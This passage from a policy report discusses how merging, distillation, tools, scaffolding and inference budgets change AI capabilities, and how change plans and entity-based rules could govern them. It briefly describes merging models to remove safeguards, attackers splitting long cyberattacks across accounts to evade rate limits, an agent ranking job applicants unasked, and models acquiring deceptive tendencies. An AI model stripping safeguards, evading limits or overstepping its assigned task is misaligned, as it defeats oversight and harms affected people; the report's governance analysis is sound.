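so the merged model keeps the whole base and half of each change. If A taught the model to refuse dangerous requests and B taught it chemistry, the merge halves both changes to the weights. Its behaviour need not change by half, however. It might keep nearly all the chemistry and lose most of the refusals, or the reverse, and the developer has to test it to find out.

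A merged model can be better at a task than any of its parents. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2025), Akiba and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI merged a Japanese-language model with two models tuned for mathematics, all descended from the same base. They used an automated search to find good proportions in which to combine them. The merged model solved about half of a set of maths problems in Japanese, while the best of its parents solved under a third.

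Merging can weaken safeguards. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues tested several popular merging methods and found that the methods passed on misalignment along with expertise, so one unsafe parent could make the merged model unsafe. The researchers reduced the problem by including safety examples in the data used to choose how much each parent contributed. This is evidence that careful merging can preserve safeguards, but it doesn't help against someone who merges models to remove those safeguards.

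### Counting the base once or twice

The European Commission counts the compute used to train all the weights that go into a merged model. This stops a developer from training several models just below the threshold, merging them, and reporting only the small amount of compute used to average their weights.

The guidelines don't specify how to count compute when the parent models share a base. Suppose a base model took 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and its developer makes two tuned versions, using another 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> on each, then merges them. If the developer counts the base once, the merged model's total is 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, below the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold. If it adds the two parents' totals, the base counts twice and the result is 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, above the threshold.

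Counting the base once is the better reading. The Commission's general rule is to include all computation that contributed to the model, and the developer performed the base training only once. The formula for the merge also contains the whole base only once. Counting it repeatedly would produce absurd results when developers average several checkpoints from one run, which is a common practice. A developer that averaged ten late checkpoints from a run of 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to report nearly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, although the average may behave almost exactly like the last checkpoint.

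If the base is counted once, the merge in the example adds only 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to either parent's total, about 6 per cent. The increase is the same whether the merged model is useless or has a new and dangerous combination of skills.

A rule based on measured change would do better, but it would need a baseline for a model with two parents. Suppose the authority has approved one parent that is good at finding software vulnerabilities and another that is good at working alone for hours. A merged model might match each parent at its speciality without exceeding it, yet be able to carry out long cyberattacks that neither parent could. The authority would have to test the skills together and compare the merged model's safeguards with those of the safer parent.

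### Checking a model's ancestry

An authority could require developers to record each model's parents (the models it was made from), the computation used to train those parents, and the source of any synthetic data. Hugging Face already lets people who upload a model name its parents and say whether they merged or fine-tuned them, but it relies on uploaders to be truthful. The required record could also include a digital fingerprint of each parent's weights, which would reveal whether anyone had later substituted a different file.

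Merging is easier than distillation to check against such a record. An inspector who has the parent models and the proportions can repeat the calculation in minutes and compare the result with the released weights, allowing for rounding. If the developer trained the model further after the merge, the inspector would need the checkpoint from just before that training. Repeating a whole distillation could take as much computation as the original run, but an inspector could repeat a short stretch of the training between two saved checkpoints.

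If the record is missing or false, the authority can test whether one model derives from another. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu and colleagues ran statistical tests on the weights of 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairs. The authority would need both models' weights, which it could demand from a company but not from an anonymous user or a foreign developer that had not published them.

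*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to test whether one model was derived from another using only their answers. On over 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the models derived from a suspected parent, and 90 to 95 per cent of the models it flagged were correctly identified. These figures would support an investigation better than a penalty. False alarms also make up a larger share of the flagged models when derived models are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 models descend from a restricted one, and a test finds 85 of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 99 unrelated models along with the 85 derived ones.

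Distillation is harder to prove than merging or fine-tuning. A student trained from its own random starting weights shares no weights with its teacher, so comparing their weights can't show that distillation took place. Similar answers are also weak evidence, because both models may have learned from the same public text, including some that the teacher generated.

The teacher's developer could prepare for this by *watermarking* its model's output, which means slightly favouring certain words in a secret statistical pattern. Sander and colleagues found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a student picks up traces of the pattern. With access to the student's weights, they could detect these traces with high confidence even when only 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked. But the student's developer could weaken the pattern by paraphrasing the text with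 another model, and the test can't detect distillation from a teacher whose output wasn't watermarked.

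## Tools, scaffolding and computation at the time of use

A company can also make a model more capable without training or merging anything. It can connect the model to a code interpreter, let it keep notes between sessions, or let it work on a problem for longer. A fingerprint of the weights would still match the version an authority had approved.

### How a fixed model can do more

By itself, a language model only turns one piece of text into another. It can write a program but can't run it to see whether it crashes. When a model has *tools*, the scaffolding carries out the commands the model writes and adds the results to the text the model reads next. When a model has *memory*, the scaffolding saves notes and later puts the relevant ones back into the model's input, so the model can continue a job too long to fit into its input all at once.

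More *inference*, the computation used to run a trained model, can also improve results. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of working before it answers, so it can notice a mistake and try something else. A scaffold can also run several copies of the same model. In Triframe, a scaffold that METR often uses in its tests, one copy suggests a strategy before each step, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The software then carries out the highest-rated action.

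Extra attempts help most when it is easy to tell whether one has worked. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into a server on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92 per cent.

Training-compute thresholds don't account for tools, scaffolding or computation at the time of use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, points out that neither the EU AI Act's threshold nor the one in the rescinded US order attached any duty to inference. The European Commission counts inference that generates private training data, but not inference that answers a customer's question or runs an agent.

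### Converting a gain into training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a way to compare these gains with the gains from training. Their *compute-equivalent gain* is

CEG = C′ / C

where C is the compute used to train a model, and C′ is the compute needed to train a similar model that performs equally well without the improvement. Researchers first test the plain model, then test it again with the tool or scaffold. Next they estimate how much training compute would have produced the higher score, and divide that by the original amount. For a fair comparison, both amounts should be the least that could produce the score.

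One of their examples uses LATS, a scaffold that makes a model write several candidate programs, test them, reflect on the failures and develop the most promising ones. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS scored higher than GPT-4 with only a few worked examples in its prompt. Common estimates put the training compute at about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-4. The gain is therefore more than

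(2 × 10<sup>25</sup>) / (2 × 10<sup>24</sup>) = 10

To get the same improvement from training, OpenAI would have needed at least another 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is more than the EU's systemic-risk threshold. LATS needed no training, but it used about 80 times as much inference, because it tried five options at each of up to eight levels and called the model twice for each option.

Gains from tools are often narrow, so this result doesn't show that GPT-3.5 with LATS was as capable as GPT-4 in general. Davidson and colleagues also examined Toolformer, a model that researchers had briefly fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a translator and other tools. On factual and mathematical questions, Toolformer beat a model trained with about 20 times as much compute, but it did not get significantly better at translation.

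The estimate is also unreliable when no larger model is available for comparison, because researchers then have to assume how fast scores rise with training compute. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points and a set of tools adds 20. The compute-equivalent gain is then 10<sup>20/15</sup>, or about 22. If each tenfold increase adds only 10 points, the gain is 100. Davidson and colleagues used this method to estimate a gain of 1.2 million on a maths benchmark for one combination of fine-tuning and repeated sampling, and they acknowledge that some such figures are implausibly high.

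Compute-equivalent gain also can't be meaningfully calculated for tasks that a model can't do at all without added tools, such as operating laboratory equipment. A regulator may care about these tasks in particular, so the measure is better for showing what compute thresholds miss than for setting a legal trigger.

### Recent measurements

More recent findings differ on how much the choice of scaffold matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites tests in which the same change of scaffold lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68 to 34 per cent and GPT-5's from 46 to 12 per cent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores at fixing software problems ranged from 33.6 to 53.6 per cent across scaffolds. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range across both models was only 73.2 to 77.6 per cent.

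METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that specialised scaffolds made no clear difference to a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which its success rate falls to half. Claude Code and Codex are coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7 per cent of statistical resamples, about what chance would give. GPT-5 did better with Codex than with Triframe, another scaffold, in only 14.5 per cent.

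These results are compatible if a badly suited scaffold can greatly lower a strong model's score, while an elaborate scaffold improves little on a simple one that already works. Sonnet 4.5 lost half its score when tested with a general-purpose scaffold instead of one built for software work. A regulator should therefore worry more about tests that use a poor scaffold than about tests that lack the newest commercial one.

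Extra computation at the time of use has a clearer effect, at least in cybersecurity. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They allowed 10 to 1,000 times as many tokens as such tests usually do, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. Scores rose substantially in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics, and less on some other benchmarks. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget could miss more of each new generation's ability.

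AISI found that models solved about 8 per cent of its narrower cyber tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that in longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of a plateau. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement.

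By contrast, METR found that raising Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its result. The tasks were different, and feedback may also matter. In the cyber tests that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the model got feedback from the software on whether it had succeeded. Real attackers often have this information too, because they can see whether they have got in.

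Even the largest of these budgets is tiny compared with the compute used for training. If the dense 400-billion-parameter model from the Californian example processed 100 million tokens, it would use about 2 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × 10<sup>8</sup> = 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, roughly a millionth of its pretraining compute.

But inference can't replace training indefinitely. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared published results from many models. On a set of difficult science questions, models trained with a tenth as much compute as others needed about 14 times as many tokens to reach the same score (1.6 million compared with 111,300). Gains from using more tokens also eventually levelled off for models from every period studied.

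This weakens Ansari's suggestion that a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP might use extra inference to match one trained with 10<sup>26</sup>. At the same exchange rate, it would need about 200 times as many tokens, and its performance might level off before it caught up. Training compute therefore still limits what a model can do, even though a rule based on it can miss a large improvement in one field.

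### Where the law draws the line

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi and colleagues classify prompting, scaffolding, tool use and different ways of sampling a model's answers as system-level techniques that do not directly modify the model. On this reading, adding them may change the AI system around the model, but it can't create a new model, however much it improves the results. For example, when a chatbot starts to remember its users' preferences, the model is unchanged but receives different input.

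Fine-tuning a model to use tools counts as changing it. If two companies gave the same model a web browser, one through instructions in the prompt and the other through fine-tuning, only the second would have modified the model. Even that change might have no legal effect, because the EU's threshold is one-third of the original training compute and Toolformer's fine-tuning took about 0.1 per cent.

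The line between model and system is harder to draw for behaviour. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared how Claude Opus 4.6 worked in two scaffolds, Claude Code and CORE-Agent, on benchmark tasks that involve reproducing published research. In Claude Code, it took 41 per cent of its answers from the text output of unmodified code and 3 per cent from looking at a figure. In CORE-Agent, those shares were 21 and 31 per cent. The researchers conclude that the effects of model and scaffold "are not cleanly separable". An authority that had tested the model in only one scaffold could therefore misjudge how it would behave in the other.

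*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, describes a case that EU law handles badly. A provider sells a general-purpose chat system that isn't classed as high-risk, then adds agentic features, such as planning and the use of external tools, that let it act with much less supervision. A customer connects the system to its internal software, and the agent begins to do work that would count as high-risk, although nobody deployed it for that purpose.

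Suppose a manager asks the agent to prepare for Thursday's interviews and, without being told to, it reads all the applications and ranks the candidates. Recruitment is a high-risk use under the AI Act. Article 25(1)(c) applies when somebody modifies a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, but here the purpose emerged from the agent's own behaviour. CERRE considers the provision poorly suited to such systems and calls for official guidance on who is responsible.

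The Act's rules on substantial modification don't solve the problem either. They apply to systems that are already high-risk, and changes are judged against what the provider assessed before putting the system on sale. A general-purpose chat system usually has no such assessment, so there is no baseline for judging whether the new features are a large change. An approval law could create that baseline if each model were approved together with a record of its tools, permissions and maximum computation.

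### Testing with the best available tools

An authority could try to account for tools before it approves a model by testing the model with the best scaffolds and large token budgets, then leaving a margin for later improvements. Davidson and colleagues call this margin a "safety buffer".

The main objection is that nobody can test a model with tools that don't exist yet. Even tests with today's tools miss some abilities. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five human-designed scaffolds, using the same model on a set of software problems. The best scaffold solved 147 problems, but the five together solved 184, so a test with only the best one would have missed a fifth of those. Some of that gap may be luck, since five attempts usually solve more problems than one even with the same scaffold.

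Regulators can still estimate the effect of giving a model more of the same resources. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to a model's success rate. For example, a model's success rate might rise from 30 to 40 per cent as its budget grows from 10 million to 100 million tokens. If the trend continues and an attacker could afford a billion tokens, the authority should plan for a success rate of about 50 per cent.

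The authority should also use more than one scaffold if developers plan to sell API access or publish the weights. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different scaffolds ranked the same models. Reliability, where 1 is perfect, was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, although the lower figure is very uncertain. For a finished product with a fixed scaffold, the authority could instead test the model and scaffold together.

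None of this helps predict new kinds of tools. A model that is harmless with a web browser may be dangerous with a robotic laboratory, and a margin wide enough to cover every such possibility would block most models. Some changes therefore need another review when they happen.

### Treating new permissions as an event

The law could require a provider to get approval before it makes a large change to what a model may do or how much computation it may use. METR used similar reasoning when it assessed the safety of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It judged the model to be a low-risk, incremental improvement, partly because it saw no "risk-critical changes to affordances", meaning the actions open to the model. If OpenAI later let the same model manage its own servers without supervision, that part of the argument would no longer hold.

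An approval might allow a model to run code in an isolated environment, send messages after a person confirms them, and use up to 50 million tokens per task. The provider would need a new approval to remove the confirmation step or raise the limit to 500 million tokens, but not to add another calendar app. Permissions work well as the basis for an approval rule because the provider chooses them in advance and can record them in a configuration file.

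The limit on computation would have to apply to each task, because a provider's total inference mostly depends on how popular its product is. If a million customers each use 100,000 tokens a day, their daily total is 1,000 times what an attack that takes 100 million tokens would use.

The difficulty is that anyone can write a scaffold. ReAct is little more than a loop, and a customer with API access could use something similar to give a model tools that the provider never offered. But the model would still run on the provider's computers, so the provider could limit how much computation the customer used.

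Current rate limits wouldn't prevent a long attack. Ansari lists Anthropic's published limits, which range from 30,000 input tokens a minute for the lowest tier of customers to up to 10 million for a higher tier. Counting only input, a customer could process 100 million tokens in about 56 hours on the lowest tier, or in 10 minutes at the highest limit. An attacker could also divide the work between several accounts. To prevent such an attack, providers would need to verify who their customers are and watch for related accounts, as well as limit the speed of each account.

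Much of the technology for governing inference already exists. Ansari rated 20 measures and found that 15 rely on technology in commercial use. These include metering tokens, controlling each customer's access, limiting an agent's actions, isolating its tools from other systems and shutting it down. A second rater checked only seven of the ratings and agreed with five.

These measures are available but don't work against every user. Ansari judged 13 of the 20 adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with a state's resources. None was adequate against a state-level organisation that runs the model itself, because the organisation could falsify the records. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards that depend on the model's own behaviour, though controls outside the model may survive.

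If people run open weights on their own machines, no provider can meter their tokens or restrict their tools. The worst-case fine-tuning test before publication would therefore also need a capable scaffold and a large token budget.

### Regulating the use

A law could also require approval for particular uses of AI, whatever model or scaffold is involved. For example, a company might need permission before letting an agent control part of the electricity grid without supervision. The company couldn't avoid the rule by building the agent from a small model with very good tools.

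But general-purpose systems have many uses, and the boundaries between them are vague. CERRE gives the example of a company that licenses a general assistant for all its staff. Its recruiters still rank applicants themselves, but use the assistant to summarise CVs and sometimes to compare candidates' skills. If such use were enough to make the system high-risk, many ordinary employers could take on a provider's legal duties without having built anything.

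An approval law could avoid much of this by covering only a short list of uses where a mistake could be catastrophic. Companies that run power grids or handle dangerous viruses often need licences already, so the authority would know whom to inspect. Providers could also withhold certain features until a customer showed it had approval. This would work for legitimate companies, but criminals wouldn't apply, so the authority would still need controls on models and permissions.

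Rules on use also depend on someone knowing what an agent will be used for. In the recruitment example, a contract banning high-risk uses wouldn't by itself stop the agent from ranking the candidates. The employer could prevent this more reliably by blocking the agent's access to job applications until its use in recruitment was approved.

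## Approving a range of changes in advance

A list of permitted tools and actions lets a provider change its product within limits without applying again. Regulators in other fields apply this idea to many more kinds of change. They approve a baseline, define which later changes the company may make on its own, and require new approval only for the rest. If the authority approves a written description of the permitted changes, that description is called a *change plan*. US regulators use versions of this method for medical software and nuclear power plants, and the EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems.

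### Change plans for medical devices

Companies generally need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell medical devices that pose more than a low risk. They need it again for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which burdens a company that wants to keep retraining its software on new patients' data. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve *predetermined change control plans*. Under 21 U.S.C. § 360e–4, a manufacturer doesn't have to apply again for a change that is consistent with its approved plan. The device must be safe and effective even if the manufacturer never makes any of the planned changes.

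The agency's current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan for AI software have three parts. Officials explained them in a webinar on the previous version, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025):

- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, such as retraining on new scans to improve accuracy.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the scores that the new version must reach.
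- The *impact assessment* compares the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, with those of the unmodified device.

The officials advised manufacturers to include only a few changes in the plan, each specific enough to test, and to keep the device within its intended use. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer checks that the plan lists the change, that it followed the protocol and that the new version reached the required scores. If so, it records and releases the update. A version that misses a required score falls outside the plan and will probably need a new submission.

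One of the FDA's examples is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers when doctors use it with a particular drug. Its plan allows retraining to make detection faster, as long as accuracy stays above a set level. The manufacturer retrains the software, makes it 20 per cent faster and finds no loss of accuracy, so it can release the update. The manufacturer then wants to sell a version for use with a different dose of the drug. The plan doesn't include this change, which could significantly affect safety, so it must apply again.

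Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, was updated under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original. The developers tested it on a locked set of cases from patients who were not in the training data. They also checked that it was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

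The law stops changes made under a plan from becoming the baseline for somebody else's product. Many manufacturers get permission to sell a device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a change plan, they must compare theirs with the version the FDA reviewed, not a later one.

Change plans are optional, and most manufacturers don't use them. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7 per cent). More than half of the 28 were in radiology, where a device often does one measurable task, such as finding a tumour in a scan.

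### Eight questions for a nuclear plant

The operator of a nuclear plant can't list every pump and procedure it will want to replace over several decades. US law therefore gives operators a set of questions instead of a list of permitted changes. The baseline is the plant's *final safety analysis report*, which describes the plant and analyses the accidents that could happen there. Under section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator must get a licence amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before making a change if it answers yes to any of these questions. Would the change:

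1. cause more than a minimal increase in how often an accident covered by the report would happen?
2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction?
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse?
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse?
5. make a new type of accident possible?
6. make it possible for safety equipment to malfunction with a new kind of result?
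7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material?
8. depart from a method of analysis that the report relied on?

The operator also needs an amendment if the change would alter the technical specifications in its licence.

Suppose a plant has three emergency cooling pumps, and its safety report assumes that each starts within ten seconds. The operator wants to replace one that starts in six seconds with an equally reliable one that takes eight. It can probably answer no to every question. The operator then proposes to control all three pumps with the same new software. One programming error could now stop all of them at once, a result the report does not cover, so the answer to question 6 is probably yes.

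The operator makes this judgement itself, but it must leave evidence that inspectors can check. The operator's records must include a written evaluation of why the change didn't need prior approval (NRC, 2001). It must also send the NRC a summary of its changes at least every 24 months. The operator keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of changes to procedures for five years.

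The word "minimal" gives operators some leeway. NRC (1999) describes plans to replace an older test, based on "unreviewed safety questions", with criteria that allow minimal increases. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule that NRC proposed in July 2026, would let operators use numerical risk estimates to answer the first two questions. It would also let operators with an acceptable programme for checking their computer models change some methods of analysis without the review that question 8 now requires.

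Many minimal increases can still add up to a large one. The regulation counts changes the operator has already made under the same rule as part of the safety report, so the operator compares each new change with the current plant. The same moving baseline let nine successive model updates go without review in the earlier example. The design limits in question 7 give some protection because the operator can't alter them without an amendment, even in small steps. An approval rule for AI would need similar fixed limits.

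### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, the EU AI Act requires a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Providers assess many systems themselves, but an independent body must assess others, so only some assessments resemble outside approval. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after the system goes on sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after it goes on sale are not substantial modifications if the provider specified them during the initial assessment and described them in the technical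 documentation.

A recital links this rule to systems that adapt automatically. A provider that retrains its system by hand every six months may therefore have to rely instead on Article 3(23), which already excludes any change the provider planned in the initial assessment.

CERRE gives the example of a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants. The retailer periodically retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications. The new data is of the same kind, but the system may become slightly less accurate for some demographic groups. The retailer could also change the system's risks without any training, by lowering the score needed to reach the shortlist. Whether either change is substantial depends partly on what the initial assessment covered. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can, and whoever checks the assessment has to make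 sure that the description still excludes some changes.

Another of CERRE's cases involves four AI systems in a hospital. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate to recommend doses of anaesthetic, and the third uses it to set the sensitivity of the patient's alarm on the ward. The fourth uses the third system's warnings to help allocate beds. The first system's provider retrains it on data from more recent patients, within an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people.

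But the other systems were built to work with the old estimates. If the first system now classes a 78-year-old as medium risk instead of high risk, the third may set a less sensitive alarm and miss a decline it would have caught before. This can happen even though the third system is unchanged and the update improved the first. A plan for the first system should therefore require its provider to test the whole chain, or at least to warn the hospital before releasing the update. A general-purpose model may have thousands of products built on it, so its developer could test only a sample and would have to notify the providers of the rest.

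CERRE suggests that officials could periodically check whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. In June 2026, it noted that the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the subject. Providers still have time because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and to 2028 for others. Draft guidance on a related law, the Cyber Resilience Act, may indicate what to expect. The factors in that draft include whether an update enables new kinds of attack or changes the likelihood of a known risk, which are similar to the questions for nuclear operators.

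### Systems that learn while people use them

A system can learn after deployment in two ways. The provider may run one copy on its own servers and retrain it on feedback from all its users, as Cursor does, or each copy may learn separately, for example from the habits of the person whose laptop it runs on. Pacchiardi and colleagues count both as changes to the model.

Changes are harder to control when each copy of a model learns separately. If 100,000 people each have a copy that learns from them, there may soon be 100,000 different models, most of them untested. The FDA wants plans to specify whether updates are automatic and whether they apply to every copy or only some, and it suggests setting boundaries for automatic updates. For a general-purpose model, a plan could let each copy adjust only a small set of extra weights and require the software to delete those weights if the copy fails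 a short test.

Software agents can be even harder to keep within a plan, because their behaviour may drift as they gather memories and respond to their surroundings. In *AI Agents under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements if nobody can trace its drift. A provider also could not show that such drift had stayed within a plan.

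### Whether the method suits general-purpose models

The medical and nuclear rules both depend on knowing what the product is for. The FDA can require tumour-detection software to reach a set accuracy because finding tumours is all the software is meant to do. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, as Pacchiardi and colleagues point out, so no short list of scores can cover everything that matters about it.

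The rules also depend on a known link between a change and its effects. Engineers can calculate how much hotter a reactor will get if a pump starts two seconds later, but nobody can calculate what a model will do after another week of training. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered whether developers could set bounds on how much a given amount of fine-tuning would change behaviour, and account for this before release. They knew of no technique for doing this and doubted that anyone would develop one soon. The experiments with insecure code support their view, since a tiny amount of training on one subject changed the model's answers on many others.

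The FDA has the same concern about generative AI. In a presentation on mental health devices, Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, asked how specific planned changes can be "given the nature of the technology", and what boundaries a plan would need for automatic updates. Innovative manufacturers often can't anticipate their changes when they apply, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, which discusses a proposal to bring change plans into EU medical device law. An AI company that gets a plan approved in January may want to train its model quite differently in April because a rival has released something better.

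Instead of predicting an update's effects, a plan can limit what goes into the update, such as data and computation, and require the developer to test the result before using it. Medical plans already work partly this way. Nobody predicted the exact weights that retraining would give Fibresolve, but its developers could not release the new version until it met its targets.

This approach works well for dangers that somebody knows how to test for, but less well for unexpected ones. The fifth nuclear question, about new types of accident, would therefore be the hardest for an AI developer to answer. The authority could reduce the problem by requiring broad safety tests as well as tests of particular skills, and by keeping some of the test questions secret. The developer should also be able to restore the previous version quickly.

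The tests can also fail if the developer has unlimited attempts. Suppose an update exceeds the plan's limit but has a 10 per cent chance of passing the test by luck. If the developer trains ten similar versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 per cent. The plan should therefore require the developer to report failed attempts and to use fresh questions to retest any later version that passes. It should also specify which test to use, as question 8 does for nuclear operators, so that the developer can't switch to an easier one.

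A change plan would work only while the developer controls the model, so it couldn't cover copies that other people have downloaded.

### An illustrative plan for one model

The following plan is invented, and its numbers are only for illustration. An authority has approved a hosted model with 400 billion weights that took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. The approval, dated 1 January, lets the developer put updates into service without a new application if they meet all of these conditions:

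- **Computation:** training since the approval totals no more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 2 per cent of the original amount. The total includes generating attempts for reinforcement learning and private training data.
- **Data:** the developer doesn't train the model on material about making pathogens or breaking into computers.
- **Permissions:** the model gets no new tools or powers, and no larger computation limit for each task.
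- **Tests:** the model's score on a hacking test is no more than 4 points above that of the approved version, and it refuses at least 97 per cent of dangerous requests. It must also pass a general safety test.
- **Expiry:** the plan ends on 30 June.

In February, the developer trains the model on 100 billion tokens of recent news and other ordinary text. In April, it starts from the February version and uses reinforcement learning to make the model better at programming. In May, it proposes to let the February version send emails without asking the user to confirm them.

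| Condition | February: newer text | April: programming | May: sending emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training since approval (FLOP) | 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Barred data | None | None | None |
| New permissions | None | None | Emails without confirmation |
| Hacking score (approved version: 30) | 31 | 35 | 31 |
| Dangerous requests refused | 98% | 97.5% | 98% |
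| General safety test | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| **Result** | **Within the plan** | **Needs approval** | **Needs approval** |

The developer can release the February update at once. It records the data, computation and test results, and explains briefly why the update is within the plan.

The April update used only about half of the permitted computation and no barred data, but learning to program also made the model better at hacking. Its hacking score is 4 points above the February version's but 5 points above that of the approved version, which is the one the plan uses for comparison. The developer discovers this only after training, so it must keep the new version secure and out of service while it applies for approval. It could instead discard the new version and try again with different data.

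The May update involves no training and doesn't change the scores, but it adds a permission, so the developer knows beforehand that it needs approval. The authority can then focus on what could go wrong when the model sends emails unsupervised, such as fraud, and doesn't need to review the whole model again.

The authority would have to set the limit on the hacking score low enough to allow for errors in the test. The plan could also miss emergent misalignment, because a small run on harmful data can stay within the computation limit, use no barred data and leave the hacking score unchanged. Only the general safety test would have a chance of detecting it, so that test must include questions unrelated to the training data.

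AI developers would have to report changes faster than nuclear operators do. A nuclear operator has 24 months to send its summary, and a developer that released an update every five hours would release about 3,500 in that time. The developer's software could automatically record the computation, data and test scores and send them to the authority each day. Inspectors could then rerun the tests on a random sample of updates and on any that came close to a limit.

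## Authorising the developer, or reviewing on a schedule

Under a change plan, somebody still has to decide whether each update stays within it. A regulator could avoid many of these decisions by authorising the company that makes the models, or by reviewing all the company's models on fixed dates, rather than tying approval to an event in a model's history.

### The case for regulating the company

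Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers, not to particular models or uses. They first criticise triggers based on models. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below California's proposed compute threshold. They also consider a hypothetical case in which a model above the threshold discovers a much more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a second model below the threshold. It would be hard to settle with any counting rule whether the law should cover the second model too, and whether the answer should change if human researchers did half of the work.

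A trigger based on dangerous properties gives developers a reason not to look for them, because finding one would bring the developer under the law. Rules on use don't help much either, because customers can rarely detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training.

Some risks also don't come from any single model. A developer might let a spy steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security. Two models can be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone. For example, a skilled agent that lacks secret information about pathogens could be combined with a weaker model that has it.

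Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking than like the drug industry. US law regulates drugs one product at a time, because a drug takes years to develop and usually gets no riskier after it leaves the factory. It regulates banks largely as institutions, because their products change quickly and a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. The leading AI companies and their budgets also change more slowly than their models do, so legislators could keep the trigger up to date more easily.

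Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to this year. A covered developer might have to report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models. Between reports, it might have to disclose any major decision likely to increase capability substantially or add a substantial risk of severe harm, whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new tool.

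This avoids the argument over what counts as a new model, but the duty to disclose major decisions still needs an event to trigger it. Somebody has to judge in advance whether a gain will be "substantial", and decide which baseline to compare it with. Ball and Ramakrishnan list possible duties ranging from transparency to nuclear-style licensing, but don't endorse any in particular.

### What a licence leaves open

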